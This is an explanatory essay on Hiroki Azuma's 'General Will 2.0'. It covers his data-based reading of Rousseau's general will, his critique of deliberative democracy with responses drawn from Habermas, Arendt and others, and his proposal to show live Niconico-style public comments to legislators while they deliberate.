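# Hiroki Azuma's critique of deliberative democracy and his Niconico model of government

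## What does Azuma mean by "General Will 2.0"?

"General Will 2.0" is the Japanese philosopher Hiroki Azuma's name for the pattern of public desires that software can compute from the records people leave online. The term adapts Jean-Jacques Rousseau's "general will", which *The Social Contract* (1762) made the sovereign of the state. Azuma treats the general will as something measurable, although most philosophers have understood it as an ideal, and he thinks search engines and online shops have begun to measure it. Building on this idea, he proposes that politicians and experts continue to debate, but in front of a live display of public feeling modelled on the comments that scroll across videos on the Japanese site Niconico.

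Azuma, born in 1971, wrote his doctoral thesis on the French philosopher Jacques Derrida and reached a wider public with a book on otaku, the devoted fans of Japanese comics, animation and games. He began *General Will 2.0* as a series of essays for Kodansha's magazine *Hon* and, according to The Japan Times, wrote the manuscript between 2009 and 2011. Kodansha published the book in Japanese in 2011, and an English translation by John Person and Naoki Matsuyama followed in 2014. In 2011, as Kato recalls in *What Is Rousseau's "General Will"?* (2019), democracy movements in Arab countries were organising on social networks, and people in Japan also looked to the internet for a new kind of democracy.

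Azuma argues against deliberative democracy, which holds that political decisions are legitimate when they come out of reasoned public discussion. It needs a public sphere, a space where citizens discuss common affairs and form public opinion; Jürgen Habermas and Hannah Arendt are its best-known theorists. According to *Towards the New Democratic Accessibility* (Teraoka 2017), the ideal requires participants to know the subject, reason well and want to discuss it openly. Azuma doubts that a modern society can count on citizens to meet these conditions. He looks to Rousseau for a theory of democracy in which the people's will can form without such discussion.

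### Rousseau's three wills

Rousseau's citizens found a community by handing over all their rights to the whole of it. The community then has a sovereign will of its own, the general will. In *General Will 2.0* (2014), Azuma stresses that this will is distinct from the government, because readers tend to confuse the two. Thomas Hobbes had people submit to a particular ruler, which left them no ground for complaint afterwards, whereas Rousseau has them contract only with one another. They may then employ a king, an aristocracy or an assembly to carry out the general will, and may dismiss any of them. So the general will of Japan, if there is one, exists apart from the Diet, the ministries and the parties, and Azuma feels free to look for it elsewhere.

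Rousseau uses three terms to define the general will. A particular will is what one person wants for themselves. The will of all is just the sum of particular wills. The general will concerns only the common interest, and book II, chapter 3 of *The Social Contract* gives a curious way to derive it. If one "takes away the pluses and the minuses which cancel each other out" from the particular wills, "the sum of the differences" is the general will.

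Rousseau then writes that if an adequately informed people deliberated while its citizens had no "communication" with one another, the many small differences between them would always produce the general will. Once factions form, he says, there are only as many voters as factions, and when one faction outgrows the rest, its private opinion prevails and no general will remains.

The University of Waterloo's *The will of all* sets out for students a common reading of the general will, on which it is whatever is in the common interest. What is in the common interest is a matter of fact that most people may fail to see, so counting their wishes is not a sure way to find it. Azuma wants a reading on which the right kind of counting is enough to find the general will.

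### Scalars and vectors

Azuma uses school mathematics to distinguish the will of all from the general will. He suggests that the will of all adds up wishes as scalars, while the general will adds them up as vectors. A scalar has only a size, so two people who weigh 50 kg each weigh 100 kg together. A vector also has a direction, so someone who moves south at 50 km/h across a surface moving north at 50 km/h appears to an onlooker to stand still.

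His political example is welfare. One voter wants more spent on the old, another wants more spent on the young. A party that ignores the direction of these wishes promises both, and the cost of social security balloons. A vector sum would set one against the other. (Strictly, the two wishes conflict only if there is a limit to the money.)

An invented example, neither Rousseau's nor Azuma's, shows the arithmetic. Three citizens each have a wish described by two numbers. The first is how far they want to shift public money towards the old (positive) or the young (negative). The second is how strongly they want the town to repair its flood wall. Their wishes are (3,1), (−2,2) and (−1,1).

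- As scalars, only the lengths count: √10 + √8 + √2, or about 3.2 + 2.8 + 1.4, which comes to roughly 7.4. This is a large amount of wanting, with no indication of what for.
- As vectors, the parts add separately: 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 and 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The total is (0,4). The quarrel over old and young has vanished, and the wish for a flood wall, which all three share, remains.

Azuma insists that Rousseau thought of the general will as something calculable, though he does not claim that Rousseau knew about vectors, a nineteenth-century concept, and he calls his own interpretation an amateur's idea. As further evidence, he cites a passage on the size of governments, where Rousseau wants the ratio of sovereign to government to equal the ratio of government to people. A state of ten thousand citizens should therefore have about a hundred governors, the square root of ten thousand.

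Others have interpreted the same sentence using different mathematics. Dobrescu (2010), in *La distinction rousseauiste entre volonté de tous et volonté générale*, develops a proposal by the French philosopher Alexis Philonenko, who traced Rousseau's language to the infinitesimal calculus. On this reading, the citizens' wills are points on a curve, and a short straight line joins each point to its neighbour, representing the difference between two citizens. As the lines multiply and shrink, their total length approaches the length of the curve, and this total, an integral, is the general will. Every difference therefore adds to the result, whereas in Azuma's calculation opposed wishes cancel out. Dobrescu also records dismissive responses, including a verdict of "sheer nonsense" from the political theorist John Plamenatz.

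The vector reading is therefore a guess, though a lucid one, and it brings two difficulties. Somebody has to choose the axes before anyone can add the wishes together. Bitter conflict and complete indifference also look alike in the total, since the first number in (0,4) would still be zero in a town where nobody cared how the money was split between old and young. That is awkward for Azuma, who later wants politicians to see what the public resents as well as what it agrees on, because they would need to see the wishes before they cancel out.

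### From will to desire, and from desire to data

The book's subtitle is *Rousseau, Freud, Google*, and Azuma uses Freud to reinterpret the general will as a kind of desire. Hobbes and John Locke explained society as a sensible bargain that people made to protect their lives and property. According to Azuma's 2013 lecture *How Will the Internet Change the World?*, Rousseau thought that sensible people would have stayed apart, and that they came together out of pity, which they felt without reasoning. A century later, Sigmund Freud developed this idea into a theory that people act on desires they do not consciously control. Azuma also says that Rousseau's word *volonté* is the one used for wanting a coffee (strictly, the verb is *vouloir*), and that it is closer to "want" than to "will". *Volonté générale* could equally be translated as "general desire".

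Some Rousseau scholars would partly agree with Azuma. John T. Scott holds that the general will rests primarily on the passions, and MacLean, in *Desire, Decision and Faculty*, reads it as a form of desire. But MacLean means a desire for the common good, while Azuma's general desire can be for anything.

Azuma illustrates the idea with 2channel, a large anonymous message board. People who, when asked about welfare benefits in company, say that a society must look after its members will write on 2channel that claimants gamble the money away on pachinko machines. Azuma remarks that these posters are often well informed because they spend so long searching the web, and that they do not adjust their opinions to one another. They therefore come very close to meeting Rousseau's two conditions. Azuma calls their feelings "unconscious" because society as a whole has not acknowledged them, although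 the posters know what they are writing. The internet has exposed what a country is unwilling to say about itself in newspapers and parliamentary broadcasts. By collective unconscious desires, he means wants and aversions that people reveal online without meaning to make a political statement.

The third step is from desire to database, the store of searches, posts, purchases and other traces that people leave behind. The records remain even though users forget most of what they looked up. In the passage that Teraoka quotes from the English edition, Azuma says that contemporary society has a "mechanism for collecting and systemizing the wills and desires of people" that requires no conscious communication. His main example is Google. The general will becomes a fact about the data that nobody has to formulate or even agree to, which is why Azuma calls it "2.0".

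Rousseau's claim that the general will never errs has alarmed his critics more than any other, since it seems to license any tyranny that speaks in the people's name. Azuma explains the claim by comparing the general will to Amazon's recommendations. Customers buy books without consulting one another, and Amazon's software uses their purchases to predict that whoever bought one book will probably buy another, which it then recommends. A customer may refuse, but the refusal is added to the database and shapes later recommendations. Nothing a customer does can contradict the database, because everything he does becomes part of it. Azuma reads even Rousseau's harshest doctrine, that a citizen must die if the general will demands it, in this way. He takes "must" to mean "very probably will", as when everyone around a person wants him gone and the atmosphere grows unbearable.

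The general will "does not err", then, in the sense that it accurately reflects what the masses want, whether or not that is decent. In the 2010 chapter, Azuma had explained the phrase differently, saying that the general will cannot fall short of the standard of what is good because it sets that standard. By 2013 he no longer defined the general will in terms of goodness. When Iwao Nakatani, the chairman of the institute where he was lecturing, asked whether it was not a common good but only information that might help in working one out, Azuma agreed. Two years later he told The Japan Times that making the unconscious visible means facing a society's ugliness, and gave the hatred that many Japanese feel for Koreans as an example.

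The Amazon example does not quite establish accuracy, let alone infallibility. Amazon makes wrong recommendations every day. Using these errors to correct the database may improve it, but the errors still occurred, and there are no purchases to correct it with from people who buy nothing on Amazon.

### The dispute over "communication"

Azuma's reading of Rousseau depends largely on the phrase *aucune communication* ("no communication"), which he takes literally. On this reading, well-informed people each put forward a wish without discussing it with anyone else, and the general will forms from those wishes. In the lecture he says that translators have mistranslated the clause, though it should be impossible to do so. As he remembers it, Takeo Kuwabara's Japanese version has "so long as they do not form factions", which he calls simply wrong. He thinks earlier readers turned the general will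 into a distant goal because they could not imagine politics without communication, which anyone who has used the internet can easily imagine.

Azuma also draws on Rousseau's life. Rousseau rejected political parties and representative government, fell out repeatedly with the salons of Paris and withdrew to the country. Azuma reads *The Social Contract* as the political theory of a recluse who wondered how people who would rather not deal with each other could still form a society. The philosopher Byung-Chul Han reads the clause the same way and blames the German translator for softening it.

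Roth and Schäfer think this is a mistake. Their *Rousseau meets Azuma* is a fictional conversation between Azuma and an old man on a park bench in Geneva, and Azuma's own words are only the quoted phrases that the endnotes trace to his book. The old man objects that in Rousseau's day *communication* meant having a connection with somebody, which the German *Verbindung* renders well. Rousseau meant the ties through which a small group sways individual votes to its own advantage, as is clear from his next sentence, which begins with factions. A note cites the political philosopher Joshua Cohen, who wrote in 2010 that Rousseau's concern "is not with communication as such but with factionalization". A faction presses its members to voice its opinion instead of their own judgement, so the vote carries less information.

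Cohen's reading fits the text better. Rousseau's next sentence begins with "but" and identifies factions as the problem. If he had objected to all discussion, he would hardly have needed to single out factions.

Azuma's view has some mathematical support, though. Dobrescu agrees that Rousseau was thinking of faction leaders who mislead their followers, but observes that the arithmetic is the same if citizens form groups honestly, through talk that respects everyone's independence. Either way, a few large differences replace many small ones. Suppose the third of the three citizens above has a long conversation with the second and comes away wanting the same as he does, (−2,2). Whether he persuaded her or bullied her, the total moves from (0,4) to (−1,5), and the town now leans towards the young.

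Whether that is a loss depends on what the sum is for. If it measures what people want, conversation disturbs the measurement, and Azuma has reason to keep people apart. If each citizen is judging the common good, which is nearer to Cohen's view, she may have learned from the conversation, and the new total may be better.

Azuma's proposal for government depends little on what Rousseau meant by *communication* in 1762, since a minister can benefit from knowing what the public resents either way. Azuma told his audience that he went to Rousseau because in the humanities one may not simply invent a concept, and the strongest move is to show that somebody said it long ago. Rousseau could also have given the proposal authority, since a citizen has to obey the general will, but Azuma gives that up. In the lecture he calls the general will a constraint that decision-makers must take into account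 but are free not to follow. Roth and Schäfer suggest that he had a bolder idea when he started the serial, a democracy that ran on the aggregated data alone. That version would have needed Rousseau's backing far more.

On the literal reading, the general will comes only from wishes that people form separately, so the records have to consist of such wishes. But late in the same lecture, Azuma says that online hatred grows when people connect with one another and build up a desire that none of them had to begin with.

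## Why does Azuma think deliberation is not enough?

Azuma wants to know what people wish for when they are apart, whereas most political theorists look for politics in what people do together. In his 2013 lecture, he named two obstacles to using the knowledge of crowds in government. One is the technical problem of collecting and analysing so much data, which he expected engineers to deal with. The other is intellectual, because political thinkers have always trusted deliberation and so regard what people mutter online as, at best, something to improve on.

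### Arendt, Habermas and an unlikely ally

In *The Human Condition*, Arendt (1958) writes that the Greeks regarded only action and speech as political and kept "everything merely necessary or useful" out of politics. Feeding and sheltering a family belonged to the household, a side of life that humans share with animals. Arendt largely agrees with them. In a passage that Teraoka quotes, she writes that a life without speech and action "has ceased to be a human life".

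Arendt does not think shared interests are enough to create politics. She says that when medieval writers spoke of a "common good", they meant only that private people shared some interests and needed someone to look after those interests while they attended to their own business. By Arendt's standard, the flood wall that all three citizens wanted in the vector example is not yet a political matter, even if someone computes the total exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt* also notes that she did not see politics as a means of satisfying individual preferences.

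Habermas, who died in March 2026, started from ordinary conversation. *Habermas's Case for Democracy*, an essay published after his death, gives the example of a promise to meet someone at a café at noon. Whoever makes the promise treats the other person as free to accept it, doubt it or turn it down for her own reasons. Habermas found the same expectation in assertions and requests. He called the ability to settle matters by giving and answering reasons "communicative reason". He thought private individuals had used it in the clubs, coffee houses and newspapers of the eighteenth century to reason together about their common interests and hold absolutist governments in check, until commercial mass media turned much of this public into consumers.

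Azuma treats Arendt and Habermas as allies, with some justification. Funaba (1998) reports in *The Consistent Thought of H. Arendt* that Habermas said he had learned his approach to communicative action from her. But they differ over social policy, the source of Azuma's main example. Gon (2007), in *The Turn to Theories of the Public*, quotes Habermas's remark that Arendt imagined a politics cleansed of such questions. She would treat the level of welfare benefits as a matter of housekeeping, while Habermas would consider it a proper subject of public argument.

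Azuma's third theorist is Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who supported the Nazis and rejected the liberal idea of politics as discussion. Schmitt thought that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy. In *The Concept of the Political*, he insists that private feelings, such as personal dislike, do not determine who is an enemy. So although he fiercely opposed the theorists of discussion, he agrees with them that politics is separate from private life.

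Azuma rejects that boundary, which he traces to Immanuel Kant. Teraoka quotes him as saying that ethics and politics in the Kantian tradition depend on "overcoming private interest and empathy". In The Japan Times' *Visualizing Japan's ugly online desires* (2015), Azuma describes the audience of the Genron Café, his venue for public talks in Tokyo. People who buy a ticket dress smartly and sit properly for two or three hours, while people watching at home with a beer may type "Shut up, you're an idiot". He calls these the "human" and "animalistic" levels, and he wants both sides of a person present at the same time.

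### The argument

Azuma's case against relying on deliberation alone runs roughly as follows:

1. Deliberation needs a space that people share, participants who are willing to look for a compromise, and enough knowledge of the subject.
2. Modern society is too complex and too divided to supply these. There is more information than anyone can take in, and each group has its own concerns.
3. People who take no interest in politics therefore go unheard.
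4. The internet did not rebuild the shared space. It exposed what people desire and detest.
5. A government that listens only to deliberation will therefore not know what people want.

According to Teraoka, Azuma thinks governments fail the public mainly because they do not know what people want, not because they refuse to act on it.

Azuma has little faith in remedies that expose people to opposing views. He recalls that the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein once proposed that the Democratic Party's website be required to link to the Republicans. Azuma replies that people who dislike politics will not look up the Democrats' website in the first place. He thinks the real opposite of a committed Democrat is someone who does not care about politics, or even about the internet.

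Azuma also thinks that a government cannot ignore feelings just because they are unreasonable. When Japan and China quarrelled over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, nationalism surged online in both countries because people were angry and alarmed, not because they had weighed up a conflict and chosen it. Azuma compares this to business, where a deal stalls if one side finds the other creepy, even if the terms are sensible. Markets don't reflect such aversions well either. Shoppers can show that they want a product by buying it, but they have no equivalent way to show that they hate one and want nobody to have it. A boycott comes close, but online they can simply write it down.

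All this leads Azuma to supplement deliberation, and he never proposes to abolish it. He thinks that mass desire can bring down a regime, as in the French Revolution or the Arab Spring, but cannot decide what should replace it. Programmers can improve shared software together because the machine shows them whether it runs. No machine can show whether a constitution is good, so somebody has to argue about values. Azuma also knows where a politics of pure feeling can lead. He admires Schmitt's reading of the general will as something close to mass fervour, but says that Schmitt devised it to justify Hitler's dictatorship. (The chronology is off, since Schmitt's *Dictatorship* appeared in 1921, but Azuma's worry does not depend on it.)

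His doubts about deliberation also depend on scale. He thinks citizens in a municipality of perhaps 100,000 people could get to know one another's characters and run their affairs over social media, and he would welcome it. He considers this impossible among 100 million people, so experts and politicians must deliberate on everyone's behalf. But they too can get carried away, and The Japan Times quotes a passage from the book in which he suggests using the public's murmurs to limit "runaway deliberations".

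### Tweets and welfare

In Japan the argument was directed at *jukugi*, or deliberation, which became a political buzzword while the Democratic Party of Japan governed from 2009 to 2012. Azuma credits this to Kan Suzuki, an upper house member who had been an economy ministry official and then taught at Keio University. Azuma was friendly with Suzuki and thought nobody in the party knew more about internet strategy. Suzuki's slogan was "from tweets to deliberation". He regarded a tweet as an immature form of public opinion, which deliberation should bring to maturity.

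Azuma grants that most people would agree with Suzuki, but he thinks politicians who take this view will never make use of what the crowd knows. He wants politicians to see what people would be embarrassed to defend, but by the time a group has talked a complaint through, its members have adjusted to one another and dropped it.

Deliberation can miss feelings that people leave out of polite discussion. People talk politely about welfare, but on 2channel some write that claimants might as well starve. Azuma asks which of the two is the real will of the people. He answers that if society is to form a will through discussion, it should adopt the reasoned conclusion and keep the benefits, even if there is a good deal of politeness in that conclusion. A government that obeyed the board would have to abolish welfare and go to war with its neighbours. But many people do resent claimants, and politicians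 who lose sight of that resentment cannot tell when it will get out of control. So policy should follow the discussion while politicians keep watching the board. Azuma compares this to how a person has to live with lust, hatred and envy, which don't go away when he pretends not to feel them.

The example makes a good case for watching, but it does not show how widespread the resentment is. A few people with free time can fill a message board, and a reader cannot tell from the posts how many others share their views.

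### Do the premises hold?

Citizens' assemblies cast doubt on the idea that deliberation can reach only people who already care about politics. Organisers choose a small group of citizens by lot to discuss a public question. *Is Deliberation Necessary?*, a Japanese study of legislatures chosen by lot, notes that such assemblies have met in many countries, including Japan. In Ireland, their recommendations led to referendums in which voters changed the constitution to allow same-sex marriage and abortion, subjects people feel at least as strongly about as welfare. An assembly can also teach its members what they need to know. Munenori Suzuki, in *Separating and Reconnecting Publicness and Deliberative Democracy*, proposes that only lay citizens should deliberate, with activists attending as experts to inform them.

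Azuma could answer that an assembly does not make anyone outside the room more interested. People can also decline the invitation, and politicians may take little notice of the result. Hirao (2019), in *Innovation in the Representative System*, cites a 2004 study by Shinohara, who found that deliberative exercises had little influence on policy, especially at the national level. The later Irish referendums show that this influence can be much greater. But an assembly reveals what people think after hearing the arguments, and Azuma also wants to know what they felt beforehand.

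Opinion polls are a more obvious problem for Azuma. A good random sample includes people who never discuss politics. Governments have used polls for decades, so they already know something about what the public wants. Azuma's best reply is the welfare example, since people may be as polite to an interviewer as they are in company. Polls also cover only the questions that pollsters think to ask. These are reasons to add online records to polls, but they do not show that the records are more accurate.

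*Can the Internet's Divisions Be Healed?* (2022), the preface to a Japanese book on online hostility, offers a different explanation from Azuma's for why the early hopes for online discussion failed. It attributes the failure mainly to one feature of the network, which gives each individual the maximum power to broadcast. If that is right, a different design might make discussion work again, and much of the hatred online comes from the way the network is built. Azuma told The Japan Times that Japan had always leaned to the right and that the internet had merely made this visible. Yet he also said in the lecture that connecting online breeds new hatred, and to that extent the network produces the desires he wants it to record.

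Habermas came to share much of Azuma's diagnosis. In a 2022 article, he wrote that a "semi-public, fragmented and self-enclosed" kind of communication seemed to be spreading among people who rely only on social media, and that it distorted their view of the public sphere. He considered this a threat to democracy, whereas Azuma sees it as a new source of information.

### What does Azuma add to Habermas?

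Azuma's two tracks resemble a model that Habermas had already developed. In *Between Facts and Norms*, published in German in 1992, Habermas distinguished the formal process in which parliaments and officials make decisions from the open and unruly informal process in which citizens form opinions. He had sketched this model as early as 1962, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*. Munenori Suzuki explains that Habermas expects the public sphere to filter interests and passions through deliberation, but also to pick up new problems through social movements and other groups. Habermas also did not expect a whole nation to deliberate in a single assembly. Bohman observes in *Complexity, Pluralism, and the Constitutional State* that Habermas builds the principles of participatory democracy into an account of complex institutions rather than defending it directly.

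Azuma's complaint that society has become too complex for deliberation therefore has less force against the later Habermas than against Arendt. Azuma's and Habermas's models differ in what passes from the public to the government. According to *Habermas's Case for Democracy*, Habermas bases the legitimacy of a decision more on the expectation that a well-designed process will produce reasonable results than on how well the decision matches the people's will. For this, the public has to supply reasons that influence lawmakers.

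Suppose low-paid workers resent their neighbours on benefits. In Habermas's model, somebody, perhaps a union or a newspaper, has to turn that resentment into a claim that others can answer, for instance that people who take on extra hours lose too much of their benefit. Azuma wants the minister to see the resentment even if nobody makes such a claim. This is a real addition to Habermas's model, because some grievances have no spokesman and some are too shameful for anyone to voice. But the minister has to guess why the workers are angry, and nobody has made an argument that could correct her if she guesses wrong.

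### Private talk as political evidence

Even if online traces are informative, a government may not be entitled to use them. The old man in Roth and Schäfer's dialogue asks why anyone should regard chatter among friends as political. He suspects that people write so emotionally partly because they know they are not in a public debate. He also asks whether anyone has the right to "patronize" them by treating their talk as political statements without consulting them. The fictional Azuma admits that he has not considered in any depth whether such talk is political.

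Arendt gives a further reason to worry about a state that collects data on what people do in private. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Public Life* points out that she thought public life is possible only if people also have a private life that shelters them from public view. Such a state would take away some of that shelter.

Teraoka defends Azuma on the ground that deliberative democracy gives everyone an equal right to speak, but only people who want to speak use it. Others may lack interest because of the way society is organised, Teraoka argues, and in that case nobody can fairly blame them for their silence or disregard their wishes. If democracy gets its legitimacy from the voices of all citizens, it has to include what silent people reveal by accident. He calls this "mis-communication", in which a message that nobody meant to send reaches a stranger. He concedes that using such messages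 risks surveillance and manipulation, and that the procedural legitimacy of doing so is unsettled.

Teraoka gives a good reason for governments to find out about people who keep silent, but the data people leave online is a poor substitute for what they would say themselves. Someone who searches for "welfare fraud" may be an angry taxpayer, a claimant afraid of an accusation or a student writing an essay, and none of them can correct an analyst who classifies the search as resentment. Roth and Schäfer add that people without proper access to the internet would be left out, so a database could replace one group of unheard citizens with another.

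Asking for consent would not easily solve the problem. The people least interested in politics would be the least likely to answer, so the citizens Teraoka wants to include would drop out again. Those who agreed would know that ministers were reading, and some would start writing with ministers in mind. Posts on an open board raise fewer difficulties than search histories because people chose to publish them. Comments on a live political broadcast raise fewer still, because viewers know that the people on screen may read what they type. But it is hard to call a wish unconscious when someone expresses it knowing this.

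## How would the Niconico model work, and how would it restrain representatives?

Azuma based his model of government on Niconico, an entertainment site that opened in 2006 and plays videos much as YouTube does. When a viewer types a comment, it crosses the screen at that moment in the video for everyone who watches later. Someone watching alone therefore seems to be part of a crowd, although its members may have watched months apart. During a live broadcast, viewers watch at the same time, and the people on screen can read the comments as they speak.

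The comments are short, and viewers do not see who wrote them. People type a row of eights to applaud, because *hachi*, Japanese for "eight", resembles *pachi pachi*, the sound of clapping. At an exciting moment the comments can cover the whole picture. They show an audience's mood, and when it changed, much better than they show anyone's reasons.

In his 2013 lecture, Azuma called Niconico and 2channel "lonely media" because people use them to vent a desire without socialising. He compared them to a concert by Hatsune Miku, a computer-generated singer, where fans roar at the stage without needing to know what the person beside them thinks. His own tweets about a planned research trip to Chernobyl had attracted little response, but he raised about 6.1 million yen for it on a crowdfunding site. He suspected that people on Twitter share only what cannot hurt them, but will support a contentious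 project if they can do it quietly.

Niconico viewers are less isolated from one another than Azuma suggests. They see other people's comments before adding their own, and they imitate jokes and insults that catch on. If the general will requires wishes that people form separately, search records would be a better source. But comment streams, unlike search records, can show how people felt about what a minister said ten seconds ago.

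### From the meeting room to the screen and back

According to Mino (2013), in *Social Media and Democracy*, Azuma's book proposes that the government broadcast all its discussions on Niconico's live service, including those of the advisory councils, which are panels of experts and interested parties that Japanese ministries consult on policy. Mino writes that the proposal started a controversy, and he thinks the demand for live broadcasts deserves consideration regardless of what happens to the comments. One person who questioned Azuma after his lecture remembered that the Diet would see the public's feelings, extracted from the internet by software. Another questioner understood that the display would include graphs and break the reactions down by type of person.

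Put together, the procedure has five steps:

1. The government broadcasts a meeting live.
2. Viewers comment while the members are speaking.
3. Software gathers the reactions and sorts them.
4. The members see the result in the room and carry on with their debate.
5. The members decide.

Azuma described the third step in more detail in 2013. Some city and prefectural assemblies were already on television, he said, so one of them would only need to let citizens' comments run over the picture. He expected companies to rush to add features if it looked like good business. One click might show how many viewers were in the constituency, or how many were men and how many were women. Comments from people who logged in under their real names might appear in large letters and anonymous ones in small letters. He thought software could estimate the sex and age of anonymous users too. In his view, all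 this was technically easy and could start as soon as politicians wanted it.

The large letters fit poorly with the rest of the plan. They would give more prominence to people willing to be identified, whereas Azuma turned to Niconico to hear what people say when nobody can identify them. Sorting by constituency is easier to justify because a representative answers to particular voters. Either way, whoever designs the display influences what members think the public feels.

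### State, society and database

A diagram in the book shows how the state, society and the database would fit together. Teraoka quotes the sentence that sums it up: "The contemporary society has two means of knowing itself: state and database." Society informs the government through the arguments of its communities and through the database. Roth and Schäfer, who reproduce the diagram, describe "government 2.0" as the interface between the two. It has to balance public argument against the data and use each to check the other.

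In a translated passage, Azuma says that the database makes up for the limits of deliberation, while deliberation keeps the database from dominating. He expects the two to clash. Politicians would have to put up with desires that look shallow and debates that seem never to end. He calls the arrangement "unconscious democracy". The public does not decide, so it is not direct democracy, but the members do not claim to voice what the public wants, so it is not quite representative democracy either.

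Azuma's wording varies in how much influence it gives the unconscious. Public Seminar's *Otaku Philosophy* (2015) quotes the book's phrase "a government guided by the unconscious", which would normally mean that the unconscious sets the direction. By 2013 he spoke only of a constraint.

The summary of a later lecture, Azuma's *Not Political, but Database, Animals*, explains why he wanted something between the public and the decision. He expected society to demand ever more transparent, real-time links between technology and democracy, and feared that they could produce "the worst form of populist radicalism". He blamed Rousseau's love of transparency for this danger. In 2013 he had given an example from Rousseau's letter to the philosopher d'Alembert. As Azuma remembered it, the people of a small town gather on a hill, put up a great tree, circle round it and applaud the policies they like,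 with nothing to separate their excitement from the decision. The letter actually describes a festival around a stake crowned with flowers, and nobody votes.

Azuma's alternative is a "semi-transparent interface", which he illustrates with a screenshot of Niconico. Comments pass over the video while it keeps playing underneath. In the same way, the public's feelings, hostile or supportive, would surround a debate without replacing it. He now calls this interface "general will 2.0", a term the book uses for the data.

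The screenshot illustrates the idea well but doesn't show how the interface would be engineered. Designers could delay the comments by a few minutes, show only totals, or let members switch the display off while somebody is speaking. Each option would make the interface less transparent and make it easier for members to miss a sudden change in the commenters' mood.

### A limit, like a budget

Azuma used money to explain what he meant by a "constraint". Even a perfectly correct policy is impossible without the money for it, he said, and equally impossible if it goes against people's feelings. Governments have always known this in a general way, but he thought the internet would let them check people's feelings in much finer detail.

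Azuma used relations with South Korea as an example. Friendship may be the rational policy for Japan, but if the two peoples have come to detest each other, a government that pushes for friendship too quickly will provoke more hate speech. He wanted officials to treat hate speech as evidence of what a policy can achieve, instead of merely condemning it.

In Azuma's scheme, deliberation sets the goal and the public's desires rule out some ways of reaching it, whereas populists treat those desires as the goal. The desires act as a constraint, much as a maximum price does for a family looking for a light, quiet house. The price limit rules out some houses but doesn't determine which of the rest is best. Similarly, the general will can serve as a warning to politicians or make a policy unworkable, but it cannot choose values or design institutions, for the same reasons that led Azuma to keep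 deliberation.

The comparison with money is flawed in two ways. A finance ministry knows its budget exactly, but nobody knows how much resentment it takes to defeat a policy. Argument can also change how people feel, though it cannot create money, so a minister who treats this week's anger as fixed may drop a policy that the public would have accepted once she had explained it.

Azuma's idea of a "beta version" would help a little with the first problem. Software companies release unfinished programs to find out what goes wrong, and he suggested that governments might publish unfinished policies and watch the response. If the response were violent, the policy would probably run into trouble somewhere. Japanese ministries already publish draft regulations and invite written comments, so the new element would be measuring immediate reactions, including those of people who would never write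 to a ministry.

He also compared the general will to *kuuki* (literally "air"), the unspoken mood of a group whose members are all thinking the same thing. They are expected to "read the air". Teraoka reports that the book already treats Niconico as a primitive prototype in this sense, because its comments create a *kuuki* that the people deliberating have to take into account. Azuma acknowledged that many Japanese criticise reading the air as a habit of closed villages, but he thought it showed that Japan already had something like his system.

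He himself pointed out that reaching an agreement requires somebody to propose something and take responsibility for it, whereas nobody is responsible for the air. His scheme partly solves this problem because identifiable members still make the decision. But a member who regrets her vote could say that the mood in the room left her no choice, and the scheme would give her a recording to support that claim.

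### An invented debate

Suppose a committee of a prefectural assembly is considering whether to close three small maternity wards and open a large one in the main city. An advisory council of doctors has said births would be safer there. An official mentions that the farthest town would be forty minutes away by car, and comments suddenly cover the screen.

Viewers post 2,000 comments in ten minutes, and 900 of them, or 45%, are hostile to the plan. The committee could take this for a fairly even split. Sorted by constituency, the figures look different:

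| Where the comments come from | Comments | Hostile | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the prefecture | 600 | 480 | 80% |
| Elsewhere | 1,400 | 420 | 30% |
| Total | 2,000 | 900 | 45% |

The chair asks what was wrong with the official's remark. A member from the mountains explains that the drive takes two hours in heavy snow, which the doctors had not considered. The committee adds a hostel beside the hospital for women close to giving birth, and publishes the new plan as a beta version. Hostile comments from inside the prefecture fall to half, and the committee adopts the plan.

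The members could see on the display when people became angry, but they needed somebody who knew the roads to explain why. As with 2channel, they could not tell how many people were angry, since sixty persistent viewers could have written all 480 hostile comments. Some other comments demanded that the new ward turn away foreign mothers. The committee had no reason to agree, but it learned that the hospital might have to protect patients from abuse.

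The committee could also have ignored the screen and closed the wards that afternoon. Azuma's scheme does not legally bind members, require them to answer the comments, or give the public a veto at any percentage. Any restraint has to come from what members learn and from their inability to claim ignorance later, since everyone watching has seen the same comments. Marukusu writes in *Video Sharing Services as Political Media* that political activity on Niconico already works somewhat like this. He regards it as a form of "counter-democracy", a term for the ways citizens watch and obstruct those in power between elections, in a country where people feel they have little influence on politics.

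An audience may also change how members argue. Azuma told The Japan Times that two Japanese people who disagree completely will avoid the subject if they are alone, but will argue if there are spectators. If he is right, a broadcast could bring disagreements into the open. But it could also encourage members to settle the matter in private beforehand.

### Why keep an elite?

Another questioner at the lecture, a management consultant named Komatsu, suggested treating politicians like shares, with a published value that rises and falls with their popularity. Azuma replied that this would take representation to its logical conclusion. The residents of Ota, the Tokyo ward where he lives, could vote in real time on every appointment in their representative's diary and use the representative as a mouthpiece. If a politician's job were only to carry out the public's desires, such a system would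 do it better. But he thought politicians had become necessary to control feelings like "I hate him" and "that's creepy", which were filling public life through the internet.

Azuma did not think the elite understood everything. He told another questioner that twenty years earlier a person could follow the national debate by reading the *Asahi Shimbun* and the monthly *Bungei Shunju*, but that Diet members no longer knew where the debate was taking place. Politicians in his model therefore need the display to orient themselves, and it also keeps them in check.

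Azuma answered two standard objections to the display. Some people ask how members could hold a proper discussion under a constant stream of complaints, and he replied that they should simply carry on. Others object that a representative cannot tell whether the complaints come from her own voters. He granted that an internet address shows only where the provider is, but said that imperfect information can still be useful. He considered both problems "a matter of attitude" and said that nothing else prevented the scheme from starting at once.

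Azuma was probably right that the technology was not the obstacle, but he expected a difficult attitude from members. To debate calmly under a stream of insults, they would have to learn to ignore the screen, and it would then no longer restrain them.

### The problem of elections

Miyamoto, a market researcher, raised the hardest question. He said that politicians who stand for reason will not win votes, because good medicine tastes bitter. Candidates will instead appeal to the same desires that appear online, so desire will drive both the politicians and the online public.

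Azuma called this question very important and said he was not sure he could answer it. He suggested that desire and reason differ in timing. People want something intensely, buy it, and wonder a little later why they spent the money. Online, people can likewise go from calling a politician wonderful to calling him the worst ever. Elections come every four or six years, which gives feelings time to settle. When the system took shape in the nineteenth century, representatives had no opinion polls and far fewer newspapers from which to learn what voters felt between elections. Since then, faster and faster media have given sudden moods more weight.

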